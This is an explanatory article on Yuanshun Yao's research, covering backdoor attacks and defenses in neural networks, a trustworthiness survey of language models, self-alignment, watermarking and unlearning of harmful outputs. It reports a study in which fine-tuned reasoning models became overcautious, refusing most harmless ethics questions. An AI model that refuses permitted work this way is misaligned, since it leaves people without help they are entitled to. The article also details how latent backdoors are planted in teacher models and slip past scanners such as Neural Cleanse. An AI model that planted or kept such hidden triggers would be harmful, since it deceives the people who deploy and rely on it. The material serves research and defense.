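# Yuanshun Yao on unlearning harmful behavior in large language models

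## Security research on neural networks, 2018–2020

Yuanshun (Kevin) Yao is a machine-learning researcher who works on removing unwanted behavior from trained neural networks. He started with image classifiers and later moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlearning here means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen behavior or the effect of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. Yao's best-known claim is from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (October 2023), in which Yao, Xu and Liu proposed training a model away from examples of bad output. They reported that this reduced harmful answers about as well as the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2% of the computing time.

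Yao earned his PhD in computer science at the University of Chicago, where Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng advised him. His dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, is dated August 2020. He then worked at ByteDance Research, part of the company that owns TikTok. By the time he presented the unlearning paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, he had moved to Meta's generative-AI group, but according to his slides he did the work at ByteDance.

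### Training, fine-tuning and RLHF

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs examples, each an input x with a desired output y, and a loss, which measures how far the network's output falls from y. The gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight goes up. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way:

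θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The computer repeats this over many batches of examples. The procedure doesn't check why an answer is right, so if some feature of the input predicts the label in the training data, the network will probably learn to rely on it, even if it is unrelated to the task.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training, since the weights already hold most of what the model needs.

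A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its loss is low when it assigns high probability to the actual next token. After training on a vast amount of text, it can continue almost any document, including abusive and dangerous ones, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they use gradient descent to train the model to imitate example answers to prompts.

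RLHF normally starts with SFT and adds two more stages. In the first, people compare the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the second, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favor answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

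People have to write the example answers and read and rank a great many pairs. The reinforcement stage needs less human labor but a lot of computing time, because the model must keep generating new text one token at a time, and the classic setup runs as many as four networks at once: the model in training, a frozen copy for comparison, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward. Yao and his co-authors later argued that a developer who mainly wants a model to stop doing something can skip most of this work.

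### Neural Cleanse

Yao's work at Chicago dealt with backdoors, hidden rules trained into a model that make it misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues published the standard method, BadNets, in 2017. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, adds it to a fraction of the training images, and changes their labels to a target of the attacker's choice. A model trained on these images learns to associate the trigger with that label. In one of Yao's examples, a green sticky note makes a classifier identify any traffic sign as a speed limit sign. The classifier still identifies signs without the note correctly, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

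In 2019 Bolun Wang, Yao (the second author) and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*, a defense for someone who has a trained model and some correctly labeled images but doesn't know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like. They looked for shortcuts. Making a classifier mistake every image for a stop sign, for example, normally takes a large change to each image, but if "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

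So the method goes through the labels one at a time. For each label y_t, an optimizer searches for a mask m, which fixes the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern Δ to put there, so as to minimize

ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

over the clean images x. A(x, m, Δ) is the image with the pattern pasted in, and f is the model. The first term is small when the model gives the altered images the label y_t, and the second charges for the size of the mask. The search adjusts λ so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the images. This yields one candidate per label, and the question is then whether any of them is suspiciously small. The authors measure how far each candidate's size lies from the median size, divide by the median of those distances (with a scaling constant), and flag any label that scores above 2 on the small side.

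They tested it on six infected models. Four had BadNets backdoors, and two had backdoors from the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger around particular neurons. All six scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 harmless labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, and one in another model. Scanning the 1,283-label model took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the search stopped early for unpromising labels.

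A defender can use a reconstructed trigger to repair the model. One repair that Wang and colleagues tested was pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the trigger. This worked on the BadNets models when the right layer was pruned. On one Trojan model, pruning disabled the reconstructed trigger much more than the attacker's real one, so a defender who tested only the reconstruction would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. With 30% of the neurons pruned, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, while the real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

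The better repair was patching "via unlearning". Yao and coauthors took 10% of the original clean training data (all of it for PubFig, a small face dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the model for one pass. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on clean images alone.

| Model | Accuracy before → after patch | Attack success before → after patch | Attack success after clean images only |
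|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig (faces) | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

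Further training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor in the BadNets models, which had to be trained on images that contained the trigger but were correctly labeled. For the Trojan models, clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor's effect. In every case, the patch needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation required to retrain from scratch. Yao later claimed much the same advantage for unlearning in language models.

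Yao's work uses "unlearning" for two different methods. The 2019 patch is ordinary gradient descent toward correct labels. The defender has those labels, because a stop sign with a white square on it is still a stop sign. The 2023 method has only prompts paired with harmful replies, and no good replies to replace them, so it has to push the model away from an output without a target to push it toward.

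Neural Cleanse is also limited by its central assumption that triggers are small and few. On the traffic-sign model, detection failed when a square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, and it became very difficult when more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. When the researchers planted nine triggers for the same label, one round of detection and patching found only one. Three rounds reduced each trigger's success rate to below 5%.

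### Latent backdoors

Most organizations that want an image classifier download a large "teacher" model and fine-tune its last layers on their own data to get a "student" model, rather than train one from scratch. This practice, known as transfer learning, hinders an attacker who has tampered with the teacher, because an ordinary backdoor is tied to one of the teacher's output labels and transfer learning discards the output layer.

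Yao, Li and colleagues got around this in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), work that appeared at the CCS security conference that year, by tying the trigger to the target's internal representation, meaning the values that a real picture of the target produces partway through the network. The attacker collects a few pictures of the target and temporarily adds the target to the teacher as an extra class. The attacker then optimizes the trigger and the weights until any image with the trigger produces nearly the same internal values as a real picture of the target. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the target's label, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to leave frozen.

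At this point the backdoor is dormant. The teacher has no label for the target, so a label-by-label scan such as Neural Cleanse cannot detect the backdoor. In the paper's example, a public face-recognition model does not include Elon Musk but contains a hidden rule that links a certain tattoo to his face. If Tesla builds a system on that model and adds photos of Musk, fine-tuning connects the model's internal values for his face to his name, and the system then identifies anyone with the tattoo as Musk. The attacker never needs access to Tesla's data or training process, and one infected teacher can pass the rule to any number of students.

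With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Yao and colleagues attributed the low figure to the digit network's small size, which leaves less room to adjust the weights; the teacher models people download tend to be large. The attack also worked when the target images came from a different source than the student's training data. Using smartphone photos of American stop signs, it succeeded 100% of the time against a US traffic-sign classifier.

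The paper describes infected students as about as accurate as clean ones on normal images. That is fair for three of the tasks, where the infected students did slightly better. On faces, the infected students scored 91.8% and the clean ones 97.4%, a noticeable loss, at least to a customer who has a clean teacher to compare with.

Yao and his colleagues then tested four defenses, and only one worked. Neural Cleanse, run on the student model, reconstructed a trigger quite unlike the real one. Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons least useful for normal inputs, weakened the attack but eventually reduced the model's accuracy below 11.5%. Blurring the input images did somewhat better, but reducing attack success below 20% also reduced accuracy below 65%. The defense that worked was fine-tuning more layers than the attacker had recommended. The trigger was at layer 14 of 16, and attack success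 fell to zero once training changed any earlier layer. Fine-tuning could erase the hidden rule only when it changed the weights that held it. However, people use transfer learning because they have little data, and with a fixed amount of data, accuracy dropped as more layers became trainable.

### The dissertation's closing argument

The dissertation adds a third project, on triggers in the physical world. An attacker in front of a door camera cannot edit pixels, so Yao and his collaborators took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers wearing nine kinds of accessory and used the accessories as triggers. Sunglasses and bandanas worked well, but earrings did not, because face-recognition models rely mostly on features of the face itself. More than half of 26 everyday accessories also set off the bandana backdoor by accident over half the time. Existing defenses did poorly. Neural Cleanse, which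 Yao had helped to invent and had already published evidence against, caught only one of the six effective triggers, an outline tattoo, which was the smallest.

His closing chapter is more speculative. He argues that backdoors are much older than the 2017 paper that introduced them, and retells a story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A friend of Minsky's had trained a network to distinguish scores of Bach chorales from scores by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in the lower right-hand corner of the pages, while the other usually had four quarter-notes. The network had been using this difference to classify the scores. Yao calls this a "natural" backdoor, with the whole note as trigger and "Bach" as target label.

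In Yao's view, the root cause is that neural networks do not reason about what they learn. They learn or memorize a mapping from inputs to outputs based on frequent patterns, without reasoning about whether a note in the corner of the page could make a piece Bach's. This seems to explain accidental shortcuts better than deliberate attacks. A system that reasoned would have reason to ignore the note, but to resist poisoned data it would also need some reason to distrust the labels.

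Yao did not expect a solution soon. He wrote that teaching networks to reason would take several major breakthroughs in theory and engineering, and that one could argue it amounts to artificial general intelligence. But companies were already using neural networks where safety and security depended on them, so he titled the passage "We Cannot Afford to Wait for the Ultimate Solution".

Some of his near-term proposals come from systems security. Whoever collects training data could sign it cryptographically at the time, so that nobody can alter it later. He concedes that this would not stop physical triggers such as sunglasses, which are already in the photo when the camera signs it. Engineers could also test networks as they test programs, for instance by fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails. In machine learning, he wanted a better understanding of what networks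 memorize, and more reliable tools for explaining their decisions than those available in 2020.

His remaining proposal was machine unlearning, which he described as forcing models to "forget" what they have learned. He gave the Neural Cleanse patch as an example and noted that the field was very new and had so far been motivated mainly by privacy. Yao was already treating unlearning as a security tool, a way to remove bad behavior from a finished model, though the passage is only a few sentences long and contains no new method, so it can hardly be read as an early version of the 2023 paper. He also saw that nobody knew how to measure success for any of his machine-learning proposals. Without meaningful metrics, he wrote, people in the field couldn't tell what they were aiming for, either in an attack or in a defense.

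## The survey "Trustworthy LLMs" and two training methods, 2023–2024

Yao ended his dissertation with the complaint that nobody knew how to measure success. Three years later, at ByteDance, he worked on a version of that problem for chatbots. The August 2023 survey *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI spent six months aligning GPT-4, or making it behave as people intend, before its release. Other developers had no clear guidance on how to check whether a model's outputs fit social norms, values and regulations. Yang Liu is the first author and Yao the second, but according to a footnote they co-led the work and are listed alphabetically.

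"Trustworthy LLMs" argues that a word like "harmful" is too broad to test or train against. In a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, in which people tried to provoke a model into bad answers, violence comes up constantly, but child abuse and self-harm hardly appear. Alignment depends heavily on its data, so a model could learn to refuse common kinds of bad requests and still fail on rare ones. The survey therefore splits trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories.

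| Category | What the model should do | Sub-categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give correct, consistent answers with fitting confidence | Misinformation, hallucination (made-up content), inconsistency, miscalibration (confidence that doesn't match accuracy), sycophancy |
| Safety | Avoid unsafe or illegal output and leaks of private data | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
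| Fairness | Avoid bias and work equally well for different groups | Injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, disparate performance |
| Resistance to misuse | Refuse to help people who set out to do harm | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering (manipulating a victim), leaking copyrighted content |
| Explainability and reasoning | Explain its answers and reason correctly | Lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
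| Social norms | Respect widely shared values | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | Hold up under attack and as the world changes | Prompt attacks, paradigm and distribution shifts, interventional effect (outputs that alter future training data), poisoning attacks |

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, is hard to classify. The survey's example fits reliability well enough. ChatGPT correctly calculates that 10 × 10 + 5 is 105, but when the user says it should be 150, it apologizes and produces a wrong calculation. TrustLLM, another trustworthiness benchmark, gives some support for treating sycophancy as a reliability problem, since it found that less sycophantic models were better at spotting factual errors in what users wrote. But Liu and colleagues also warn that a sycophantic model might encourage a user to do something unethical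 or illegal, which is a safety failure. Sycophancy also needs a different remedy from ordinary mistakes. Teaching ChatGPT more arithmetic wouldn't help, since it had the right answer and gave it up, perhaps because its training rewarded compliance too much.

"Trustworthy LLMs" classifies copyright leaks, such as reproducing a novel, as misuse and privacy leaks, such as revealing a phone number, as a safety problem, though in both cases the model may be repeating text it memorized. The privacy section briefly mentions machine unlearning in a list of techniques whose effectiveness and efficiency on large language models it calls unclear. Two months later, Yao and two co-authors proposed using unlearning to address harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations.

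### Testing six models

"Trustworthy LLMs" compared six models on eight of the sub-categories: davinci (the original GPT-3, with no alignment training), Meta's small OPT-1.3B, Google's FLAN-T5, a partly aligned GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Language models did most of the work that would otherwise have required hundreds of human labelers.

For the safety test, text-davinci-003 extracted keywords such as "revenge" from Anthropic's conversations, and the researchers cleaned up the list by hand. The same model then wrote 984 unsafe questions around those keywords. ChatGPT would have been too well aligned to write them, and davinci couldn't follow the instruction. Each of the six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers contained anything harmful. ChatGPT and GPT-4 passed nearly every time, though GPT-4 was grading its own answers too. The researchers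 say they also audited results by hand.

The models did much worse on gender stereotypes. The test had 361 multiple-choice questions, such as who is more emotional in relationships, and the right choice was to refuse to pick. The models refused only 30% to 60% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4's performance. According to the main text, refusals rose with the degree of alignment, but the chart's caption describes GPT-4 as doing especially badly, for unclear reasons.

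"Trustworthy LLMs" tests for copyright leakage by giving each model 350-character passages from 1,000 places in the first Harry Potter book and comparing the next 50 characters it generates with the original. Davinci produced a nearly identical continuation almost 20% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 18% of the time. Alignment had made almost no difference, which the survey attributes to the training data, since a model can repeat the book if it was trained on it.

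The scoring in the misuse tests could mistake nonsense for a refusal. On requests for terrorist recruitment posts, smears of celebrities and attack code, the unaligned davinci and OPT-1.3B scored better than two of the aligned models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, although they hadn't refused anything. When the prompt asked for fake stories about Miley Cyrus, davinci produced unrelated nonsense, and GPT-4 marked it as a refusal. On extreme political arguments the ranking nearly reversed, because the better models treated the request as a writing exercise and did it well. Liu and colleagues concluded that teaching a model to follow instructions without also making it trustworthy can be worse than not aligning it at all. The scoring flaw also matters for Yao's unlearning work, since a model trained away from harmful answers may produce gibberish and still get a good score if only harm is measured.

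"Trustworthy LLMs" mainly found that more aligned models did better overall, but by amounts that varied across categories. The variation is well supported. The overall advantage is hard to credit to alignment, because the six models also differ in size, maker and training data, and the survey ranked them by what their makers had said publicly about alignment. GPT-4 was much more capable than OPT-1.3B, and that alone would help on a test such as choosing the correct answer from a supplied passage.

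"Trustworthy LLMs" reused its test data for training. If GPT-4 had judged an answer harmful, that answer and its prompt became a negative example, and a harmless answer became a positive one. The paper used 433 prompts with positive answers for SFT and 443 prompts with both kinds to train a reward model, then tested on 100 new prompts with GPT-4 as judge. For GPT-2, a small older model, the judge preferred the SFT version on 71% of prompts and the original on 13%. Adding reinforcement learning made little difference. The judge preferred the result on 38% of prompts and the plain SFT model on 32%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For LLaMA-7B, a larger open model from Meta, the judge preferred 78% of the SFT outputs. Because GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final grades, these numbers mostly measure how well a model learned to match GPT-4's judgments. Still, the pipeline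 produced automatically labeled negative examples, which Yao's unlearning method needs.

### Later evidence on alignment and trust

A better test of whether alignment makes models more trustworthy is to compare the same model before and after alignment. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this with four models of up to about 7 billion weights. They used supervised fine-tuning and then one of two preference-learning algorithms, with roughly 100,000 examples from Anthropic's general-purpose preference data.

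After training, the models failed to flag about 39% of immoral acts, down from 56.8%. But their rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, truthfulness fell by 25%, and privacy leakage rose by 12%. Toxicity barely changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the models accepted more stereotypes because training had made them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user claimed. If so, sycophancy, which the survey classes as a reliability problem, was causing fairness failures. The result undercuts any general rule that more alignment makes a model more trustworthy. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's training had the same effect, because the study used small models and one dataset, while the big laboratories used their own data.

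The survey's scores are out of date. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review that reuses the seven categories, reported that GPT-4 and other leading models met more of the criteria in repeats of earlier tests. Later results still support the case for testing each category separately. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, with the ordinary chat models they came from. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but the safety score fell from 80% to 20% and the privacy score from 77.6% to 17.3%.

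The safety drop comes from models that learned from a stronger model's outputs, and the privacy drop from different models, which were fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. The fine-tuned models also became overcautious, refusing 82.73% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.52%. Kini and colleagues also found that many developers' reports on their own models covered safety, but almost none covered privacy or toxicity. Liu and Yao had complained about a similar gap three years earlier.

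In a February summary, the MIT AI Risk Repository (2026) presented *Trustworthy LLMs* as the 30th framework in its catalog of AI risks. The entry shows that people still use the survey's list as a reference, but it doesn't test whether the categories are the right ones.

The list has large gaps. Nearly everything on it concerns text that a chatbot produces in reply to a person. It has no sub-category for a model that deceives its developers, behaves differently when it is being tested, resists correction, or does damage while carrying out a long task with access to other software. It also has none for excessive refusal, and several of the tests count every refusal as a success. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier taxonomy that includes harms from automation and damage to the environment, but they left both out of their own. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete.

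### Self-alignment from 64 examples

The survey closes with open questions, including whether RLHF is the best way to align a model. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, January 2024) proposed a method for developers who have fewer than 100 good examples and cannot afford more. Earlier methods had also let a model write its own training data, but most relied on handwritten rules. One used 16 general principles and needed a model with 65 billion weights, because smaller models struggle to apply abstract rules. Guo and colleagues wanted the model to imitate examples instead.

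Their method, ISARA, starts with a small seed set of questions and good answers, 64 pairs in the experiments, and then works in rounds:

1. The program puts eight existing pairs in a prompt, and the model continues the pattern by writing a new question.
2. The program looks up the most similar earlier questions, puts them and their answers in a second prompt, and the model answers the new question in the same manner.
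3. After 512 new pairs, a filter throws out duplicates, near-copies, answers that merely repeat the question, and anything under five words.
4. SFT on the surviving pairs and the original seeds produces a better model, which writes the data for the next round.

The process stops when fewer than 30% of the new pairs survive the filter, or after a fixed number of rounds. The researchers tested it on three kinds of harmful question from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, with 250 test prompts for each. The harmful rate is the share of answers that a separate classifier flagged. The last column shows the results without any training, when the program only puts similar seed examples in the prompt.

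| Test (harmful rate) | Original | SFT on 64 seeds | ISARA | Examples in prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, LLaMA-7B | 37.6% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Discrimination, OPT-6.7B | 47.2% | 22.0% | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| Hate speech, LLaMA-7B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech, OPT-6.7B | 24.4% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Unethical behavior, LLaMA-7B | 24.8% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
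| Unethical behavior, OPT-6.7B | 24.0% | 21.6% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

ISARA beat plain SFT in every comparison. The authors write that it also beat the prompt-only method on both models, but it did so in only four of the six rows. Working in rounds seemed to help. Two rounds of 512 pairs left LLaMA-7B with an average harmful rate of 5.6%, compared with 12.8% for a single round of 1,024. Training on one kind of harm also reduced the others, and a separate scoring model found no loss of helpfulness.

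The weak point is the filter, which doesn't check whether an answer is safe or true, so a bad answer of reasonable length goes into the training set. This may be why the harmful rate of the smallest model, OPT-350M, rose from 29.5% to 34.9% in the first round, though it fell to 22.1% in the second. OPT-6.7B improved on a test of common misconceptions, but its answers still resembled the false reference answers more than the true ones.

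Guo and colleagues didn't compare ISARA with RLHF, on the grounds that RLHF needs a different kind of data and far more of it. That is a fair reason, but developers can't learn from the paper how much quality they would give up by using ISARA instead. Unlike unlearning, ISARA needs good answers to harmful questions to start from, though only a few dozen.

### A watermark in the weights

*Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Yao and Liu, March 2024) addresses a different problem, how a company can recognize text that its own model wrote. The usual watermark is added as the model writes. At each step, a program randomly splits the vocabulary into two lists and nudges the model toward words from one of them. The text reads normally, but a statistical test can detect the excess of words from the favored list. Paraphrasing can remove this signal. And if a company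 publishes its model's weights, the published model is unmarked, because the watermark is in the sampling program.

Xu and colleagues put the watermark into the weights instead. They train a second language model as a detector, which gives a score D(x, y) for how likely it is that the marked model wrote answer y to prompt x. The two models share one objective, to minimize

E[ D(x, y_human) − D(x, y_marked) ] + λ·Reg(θ_w, θ_o)

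The first part is small when human text scores low and the marked model's text scores high. The second part penalizes the marked model, with weights θ_w, for drifting away from the original, θ_o. Ordinary gradient descent can't minimize this objective directly, because producing y_marked involves picking words at random. The method therefore uses RLHF, with the detector as the reward model. The detector first learns to distinguish human text from the original model's. Training then alternates between two steps. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its text scores higher, while the detector stays frozen. The detector then trains on the new text while the language model stays frozen. A company that is already running RLHF can add the detector's score to the usual reward, so the main addition is one more reward model.

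In the tests, OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B continued news articles and answered safety questions. The table shows how much human text each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 99% of the model's text. KGW is the two-list method described above, and ITS is an alternative that picks words with a secret key.

| Model and task | KGW | ITS | Detector alone, model unchanged | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
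| OPT-1.3B, news | 57.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Llama2-7B, news | 76.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| OPT-1.3B, safety | 81.8% | 67.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 82.5% | 60.4% | 17.0% | 3.8% |

The full method did best in three of the four settings, with little or no loss in text quality. In the fourth setting, Llama2-7B on news articles, a detector could tell the model's unwatermarked text from human writing with 1.3% false alarms. The detector must therefore have learned partly how machine text differs from human text in general, whereas a watermark is supposed to identify one particular model.

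Xu and colleagues checked this by testing the detectors on text from the other language model. For OPT-1.3B on news, the AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), fell from 0.9985 to 0.9053. Adding the other model's text to the training data raised it to 0.9994. But for Llama2-7B on safety questions, the same fix reduced the AUC on human text from 0.9783 to 0.8929. A company can't collect samples from every rival model, so this limit is more serious than the "minor out-of-distribution problems" Xu and colleagues describe.

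The watermark held up well against paraphrasing. Random word replacement weakened it more than it weakened ITS, but once the training data included damaged text, the detector performed almost as well even with half the words replaced. Training against one paraphrasing program also helped against another.

These attacks all change the text, whereas someone who downloads the weights can change the model. This is a concern because in Yao's work on latent backdoors, fine-tuning the right layers completely erased a hidden rule. Yao and coauthors don't know whether an old detector would still work after the company updates its model. They suggest that their watermark might be harder to forge than the usual kind, but offer no experiment to support this.

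An, Liu and colleagues (2025) also apply reinforcement learning to the word-list method in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*. They use it to choose the lists, which most earlier systems drew up by rules of thumb. Their four goals are easy detection, good text, resistance to removal and resistance to forgery. They report that rewarding all four directly makes training unstable, because the goals partly conflict. There are also so many possible lists that the system can find ones that earn a high reward without making a good watermark. They designed the framework to address both problems. Xu and colleagues had rewarded detection and text quality, and left forgery as a question for discussion.

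## How "Large Language Model Unlearning" works and what it showed, 2023

The unlearning method that Yao and colleagues proposed three months before ISARA needs no good answers to harmful questions, while ISARA needed a few dozen. They assume a developer who has a pretrained model and a collection of bad outputs, but no money to hire people to write better ones and no other model that could write them. Bad outputs are easy to collect because users report them and red teams, who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, can automate much of the search.

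The developer puts these outputs and the prompts that led to them in a forget set. The outputs don't have to come from the model's training data, or even from this model, since they stand for a general concept such as harmfulness. The developer also needs a normal set, which pairs harmless prompts with any reasonable answers.

Yao and colleagues set four goals. After unlearning, the model's answers to prompts in the forget set should differ substantially from the recorded bad answers (effectiveness), and the change should carry over to similar prompts outside the set (generalization). Answers to ordinary prompts should stay as close as possible to the original model's (utility), and the procedure should require far less computation than retraining (low cost).

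The method doesn't require a good answer to a harmful question. A blank line or a string of random characters counts as success, and Yao and colleagues expect nothing better from training with only negative examples. They argue that a developer with few resources should stop harmful answers first, because one among hundreds of replies could destroy a user's trust at once, and good answers couldn't make up for the damage. Another unlearning method from the same month could leave a model answering that Harry Potter is an actor or a director, and they would rather it gave no meaningful answer.

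Machine unlearning usually has a stricter aim in one respect, which is to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data. Researchers test this by retraining a model without the data and comparing the two. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for this. Matching a retrained model would also be the wrong target here, because a model that had never seen one particular harmful answer might well produce another.

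### The update rule

At each training step the method changes the weights θ according to three losses at once:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

The developer chooses ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, which set the strength of each part. Two of the losses use the ordinary loss for an answer y to a prompt x:

L(x, y; θ) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; θ)

The loss adds up the negative log probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It leaves out the tokens of the prompt because Yao and colleagues found that unlearning worked much better that way.

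The **gradient ascent (GA)** term is L_fgt = −Σ L(x_fgt, y_fgt; θ), summed over the forget set. Minimizing this negated loss increases the model's loss on the recorded bad answers, which pushes the model away from them. If an unaligned model is likely to start its reply to a question about hurting people with "Gun" or "Poison", gradient ascent lowers the probability of those tokens directly. RLHF would do so indirectly, by making better answers more likely than these over many rounds.

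The **random mismatch** loss, L_rdn = Σ L(x_fgt, y_rdn; θ), applies ordinary training to deliberately wrong pairs, averaged over a set of unrelated answers y_rdn for each harmful prompt x_fgt. The released code, ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), draws five answers at a time from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the pool includes answers that TruthfulQA lists as incorrect. When asked whom to steal money from, one unlearned model replied that nothing in the universe is as massive as the solar system.

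**Holding normal behavior in place.** L_nor = Σ KL(P_original ‖ P_θ), summed over the answer tokens in the normal set. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With the original model as P, the penalty is large wherever the new model gives very little probability to a token to which the original gave a high probability. RLHF normally uses the divergence in the other direction. Yao and colleagues chose this one because it forces the new model to keep giving probability to everything the original might have written.

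In their experiments, "GA" means ascent plus the KL term, and "GA+Mismatch" uses all three parts.

### What ascent does to one token

Take a single position in a harmful answer, where the recorded token is "Poison". The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Let z be the logit of "Poison" and p its probability. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to z is p − 1. Ordinary training with a learning rate η would therefore raise the logit by η(1 − p), and ascent lowers it by the same amount:

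z ← z − η(1 − p)

The logit falls by only 0.01η at p = 0.99, but by 99 times as much, 0.99η, at p = 0.01. So ascent is weakest when the model is nearly certain to give the bad token, and close to full strength when the token has become very unlikely. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning loss, treats this as a basic defect of ascent, since the reverse would be better.

Mismatch speeds up the slow start. Suppose the unrelated answer begins with "The", which has almost no probability at this position. Training toward "The" raises its logit by nearly η and lowers the logit of "Poison" by ηp, or 0.99η when p = 0.99, so mismatch causes almost all of the early change in this example. The calculation is exact only for the first token of an answer, because after that the two answers have different preceding text.

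Yao and colleagues consider the loss on a whole bad answer. A step of gradient ascent raises this loss by approximately λ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the loss and λ is the step size, so the step has little effect when g is small. Adding a random answer with gradient g_rdn changes the loss by a further −λ g·g_rdn, which raises it more when the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Yao and colleagues can only hope that some of the random answers will have such gradients.

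The slow start may matter less in practice than this analysis suggests, because ByteDance's code uses the AdamW optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step.

Ascent is more troublesome when p is already tiny. At p = 0.000001 the model would practically never write "Poison", but ascent still pushes at 99.9999% of full strength. The loss −log p can rise forever, so something else has to stop the ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) states formally that bare gradient ascent has no stationary point, meaning no setting of the weights at which the updates would stop.

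ByteDance's script is meant to stop after about 1,000 steps or when the loss on bad answers reaches 100. But it compares 100 with the negated loss, which is never above zero, so the second condition can't be met. The run ends because the steps run out and because the script steadily reduces the learning rate to zero over those 1,000 steps.

Ascent also shifts the probability it takes from "Poison" to other tokens. It raises each of their logits by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse as the unwanted token becomes less likely. If the most likely alternative is a space, more ascent makes it even more likely, which may be part of the reason unlearned models so often repeat one character. The KL term does little to prevent this because it applies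 only to normal prompts.

### Lessons from the trial runs

Yao and colleagues worked out the practical details on OPT-1.3B, using harmful question-and-answer pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the bad answers passed 60. If that is an average per token, which is how the released code computes it, the model gave a typical token of those answers a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. Yet it still supplied an insult when asked for insults for someone with smelly hair. It produced nothing but whitespace only after about 1,000 batches.

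This is probably because the loss covers only the recorded answer, and the model can be insulting in many other ways. In an image classifier, lowering the probability of one label leaves few other ways to produce the same behavior. Yao and his coauthors recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has become abnormally high. A developer therefore can't use the loss to decide when to stop, and has to read what the model writes.

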